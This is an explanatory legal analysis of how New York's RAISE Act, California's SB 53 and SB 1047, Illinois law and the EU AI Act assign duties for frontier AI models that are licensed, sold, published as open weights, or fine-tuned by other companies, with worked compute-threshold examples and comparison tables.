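In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. These rights cover the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the models. They were to stay exclusive until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published amended terms that keep the 2032 date but make the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI serve customers through any cloud company.

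OpenAI would have remained the large developer under both sets of terms because it never gave up its own rights. It is also the frontier developer under the current acts for any model it trained with more than 10^26 operations.

In practice, Microsoft and OpenAI share control of OpenAI's models. Microsoft runs the models for its own cloud customers, so it can test them and switch off that service, and it has to guard the copies in its data centres. OpenAI can test the models and withdraw them from its own products, but it can make Microsoft withdraw them only if the contract allows it.

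Suppose Microsoft loses control of an OpenAI frontier model, someone is hurt, and Microsoft takes two weeks to tell OpenAI. New York's act does not require Microsoft to tell OpenAI, or to report the incident itself if the model is OpenAI's. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when OpenAI learns of the incident, so the state might not hear about it for 17 days, even though neither company broke the act.

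Microsoft also trains its own models, and if one of them has passed 10^26 operations, Microsoft is a frontier developer too. The New York State Senate's amended text requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying "a new frontier model", without limiting this to models it trained. Read literally, the text would require Microsoft to publish a report before offering a new OpenAI model to customers. The duty to report incidents, however, covers only a developer's own frontier models.

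Responsibility for security is harder to divide. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how it protects "unreleased" weights, which most naturally means weights the developer has not published. If the word meant the weights of a model that outsiders could not yet use, the duty would end when a chatbot launched, even though a thief could still do great harm with the weights. OpenAI's framework should therefore cover the copies Microsoft holds, but Microsoft has to do much of the work of protecting them.

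### When the staff leave with the licence

Some deals combine a licence with hiring the licensor's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, along with most of its employees, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. The press reported a licence fee of about $620 million. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, and Google made one with Character.AI.

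Inflection said training its Inflection-2 model took about 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold. If the model had exceeded that threshold and the current acts had applied, Inflection would have kept all its duties after losing most of the people who could carry them out. It could still have withdrawn its own service, but the engineers who knew how to test the model would have been at Microsoft. Microsoft would have had no duties for the model unless Microsoft was already a frontier developer.

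The $620 million fee, like the price of a model sold outright, could also have put Inflection in the heavier tier the following January, soon after its safety staff had moved to Microsoft.

Britain's competition regulator treated the Inflection deal as a merger because the team and its know-how had moved together, and then cleared it. The AI acts have no such test. A court would probably not treat the deal as a merger to transfer the duties under those acts, because Inflection stayed in business and kept its models.

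| Arrangement | Who can test the model? | Who can secure the weights? | Who can withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer uses the developer's online service | Developer; customer from outside | Developer | Developer |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Both companies | Each for its own copies | Each from its own service |
| Licence combined with hiring | Mainly the licensee, which has the staff | Each for its own copies | Each from its own service |
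| Open-weight release | Anyone with enough hardware | Nobody can keep them secret | Nobody, once others have copies |

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps its legal status because it still "has trained" the model. Publishing the weights also counts as deploying the model, because it lets others copy and modify it. A transparency report is therefore due by the time of release.

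Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it controls only its own copies. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can release a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. It also loses most of its ability to notice incidents, because it can't check the logs of other people's copies as it could for a chatbot it runs itself, and it may learn of an injury from news reports. It must presumably still report the incident when it finds out, but the act doesn't require it to monitor other people's copies.

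The amended act is harder to apply to modified copies. Legislators had agreed with Governor Hochul to clarify how developers should report incidents involving models that outsiders have modified, but the act contains no rule on this. If someone else retrains a published model and the new version causes a death, the original developer has to decide whether that version is still one of "its frontier models".

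SB 53 raises a similar question by requiring a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The blog post *More on SB 53* asks who must have made the modification, since the original developer may not know about a change and the person who made it may be uncooperative or anonymous. New York's text uses the same phrase but answers the question fairly well, because it requires a frontier developer to publish the report before deploying the modified version, and a developer does not deploy a version that a stranger made and released.

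The original RAISE Act set stricter rules for the period before release. Under the New York State Senate's signed text, a large developer's testing procedure had to examine whether someone could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models also covered that risk. But harm caused by other people counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it and the developer could have foreseen and prevented it.

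Testing for modification matters because modification can be very cheap. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, $200 buys about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of the American threshold. A compute threshold low enough to cover this kind of modification would also cover students and hobbyists. The developer is much better placed to consider the danger before it publishes the weights, and the amended act would be stronger if it had kept the requirement to test for it.

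### Whose compute counts?

Larger modifications could give the modifier its own duties. Under SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York copied this rule.

The rule is clear when one company does all the work. If it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. When a second company makes the modification, there are two possible readings:

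- **Inherited compute.** The original run counts no matter who carried it out, because the words "the developer applies" describe only the later modifications.
- **Own compute.** "The developer" means the same company throughout, so a modifier counts only the operations that it used itself.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative across the original training and later changes. This fits the first reading but does not settle what happens when two companies are involved.

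Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. An unrelated start-up, which has never trained a large model, then fine-tunes it with 10^25 operations. At early 2026 rental prices, the fine-tuning would cost about $6 million to $20 million, depending on the chip and number format.

inherited compute: 3 × 10^26 + 10^25 = 3.1 × 10^26 operations

own compute: 10^25 operations

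The start-up's version is a frontier model under the first reading but not under the second. Under either reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer and has no duties. In California and New York, a frontier developer must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the start-up has used only a tenth of that amount.

The start-up built on the laboratory's weights, so it used the product of the laboratory's compute, not the compute itself. One could argue that it "used" the compute too, because the definition refers back to the whole technical test, including the rule on modifications. That reading is strained, and it would also make a student who fine-tuned the model on a single chip a frontier developer, which legislators worried about burdening small companies can hardly have wanted.

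The start-up's position may be weaker in Illinois, where a frontier developer is a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. If fine-tuning counts as training and the laboratory's compute counts towards the start-up's model, the start-up could be a frontier developer there.

In New York and California, the choice of reading matters most for a company that modifies a model and is already a frontier developer because of another one. Under the inherited-compute reading, the company would have to publish a transparency report before releasing its modified version and report incidents involving that version, whereas the own-compute reading would let it treat the version as an ordinary model. Microsoft could face this question if it had a frontier model of its own and fine-tuned one of OpenAI's.

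Neither reading gives either company duties if each one's share of the compute is below the threshold. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company later adds 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model with no frontier developer if inherited compute counts, and not a frontier model at all if only a company's own compute counts. A single company that did the same work would have duties. In New York, two companies that planned the split together would probably count as one person, but strangers who built on each other's published work would not.

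The inherited-compute reading fits the grammar better, and the separate requirement about the person's own compute keeps that reading from covering everyone who fine-tunes a large model. New York could confirm this by regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency lacks comparably broad rulemaking power, so the legislature would probably have to clarify the definition there. California's yearly review of its definitions offers an opportunity to do so, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the open-source community among those whose views the review must consider.

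### Separate thresholds for modifiers

Under the final text of California's vetoed SB 1047, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A smaller modification would have left the result a derivative of the original, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in his *Guide to SB 1047*, so the original developer had a reason to worry about what others did with its model. SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, while SB 53 does not make them liable for it, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

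The $10 million condition would rarely have changed the outcome until computing became considerably cheaper. At early 2026 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost between about $17 million and $59 million, so a company that reached the compute threshold would normally have met the dollar condition too.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. "Provider" is the EU's term for the organisation with the duties. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same new data takes more compute. A fixed number would treat a small adjustment to a very large model like a major change to a small one.

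The table shows what happens when an unrelated company with no frontier model of its own modifies the laboratory's 3 × 10^26 model with three different amounts of compute.

| Rule | 10^25 operations | 5 × 10^25 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | No duties | No duties | Frontier developer |
| SB 1047 | Not a new covered model | New covered model if it costs over $10 million | New covered model if it costs over $10 million |
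| EU guidelines | Not a provider (one thirtieth) | Not a provider (one sixth) | Provider (two fifths) |

For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the EU and American thresholds are both 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 3 × 10^27, the EU threshold would be ten times the American one. The EU rule is stricter for smaller models. If the original model used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, someone who modified it using 10^25 operations would become a provider.

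A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the EU's own threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10^25 operations, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24. The start-up that used 10^25 operations would then be a provider, although it would not have been if the laboratory had disclosed its figure. Open-weight developers usually publish the number of parameters, and often the number of training tokens, so modifiers of their models can roughly estimate the compute.

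A new provider of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the duties are much heavier. The EU presumes that the modified version also poses systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

Orrick finds the rules less certain for modifications below the one-third threshold. The guidelines do not identify who is responsible for these smaller changes, which suggests that the original provider is, even if it had no part in them. Orrick suggests an exception when the modifier sells the model under its own name. That exception would cover a great many companies, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It is also unclear whether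 several small modifications count together toward the threshold, so Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer guidance under which a modifier's duties may also depend on how much operational control it has. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but its AI Office planned to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE.

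### When one company builds and another sells

European law also covers cases where one company builds a model and another markets it. It defines a provider as an organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A retailer that commissions a model from a laboratory and sells it under the retailer's brand is therefore the provider. If the laboratory instead develops the model for itself and then supplies it to the retailer in the EU, the laboratory is the provider, and the retailer may have separate duties for the product it builds around the model.

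The American acts would normally make the laboratory the frontier developer in both cases. The phrase "initiated the training" more naturally describes starting a training run than signing a contract for one, though it might cover the retailer that ordered the model. The EU rule is better suited to commissioned models, because it puts the duties on the company that decides to sell the model. It is less useful for models that a laboratory keeps for its own research, which may never reach the market.

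In Europe, a frontier developer keeps its duties even if it releases a model openly. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the models have systemic risk.

### What contracts can add

A licence can fill many of the practical gaps. Orrick recommends that providers require licensees to report modifications, supply documents and allow audits, and that providers restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed. A frontier developer could also require licensees to report incidents within 24 hours, so that it has enough time to investigate before New York's deadline. In return, a licensee could ask for the developer's full test results, since the public summaries may omit details the licensee needs to run the model safely. In a licence-and-hire deal, the licensor could require its former staff to help with testing and incidents for a few years.

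None of this changes who has the duties under the acts. If OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft would file all incident reports, New York could still penalise OpenAI for an unfiled report that it knew was due. OpenAI could then recover the money from Microsoft if their contract allowed it, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements to cover another company's penalties. Both versions of the RAISE Act let a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for harm, but that argument is unlikely to excuse a missing report.

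The state isn't a party to the contract, so it usually can't enforce the licensee's promises either. Its one indirect route is through the developer's own framework, which a large frontier developer must follow. If the framework commits the developer to audit every licensee once a year, skipping an audit is a violation. Regulators could make licences more effective by encouraging developers to put such commitments in their frameworks, though a developer that expected penalties might promise less.

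Contracts are weakest for open-weight models. A developer can forbid dangerous uses in the licence, but it cannot easily sue someone it can't identify, and winning would not recover the copies. In Europe, a model can also lose its open-source status if its licence has too many conditions, although the Commission accepts reasonable, specific limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.
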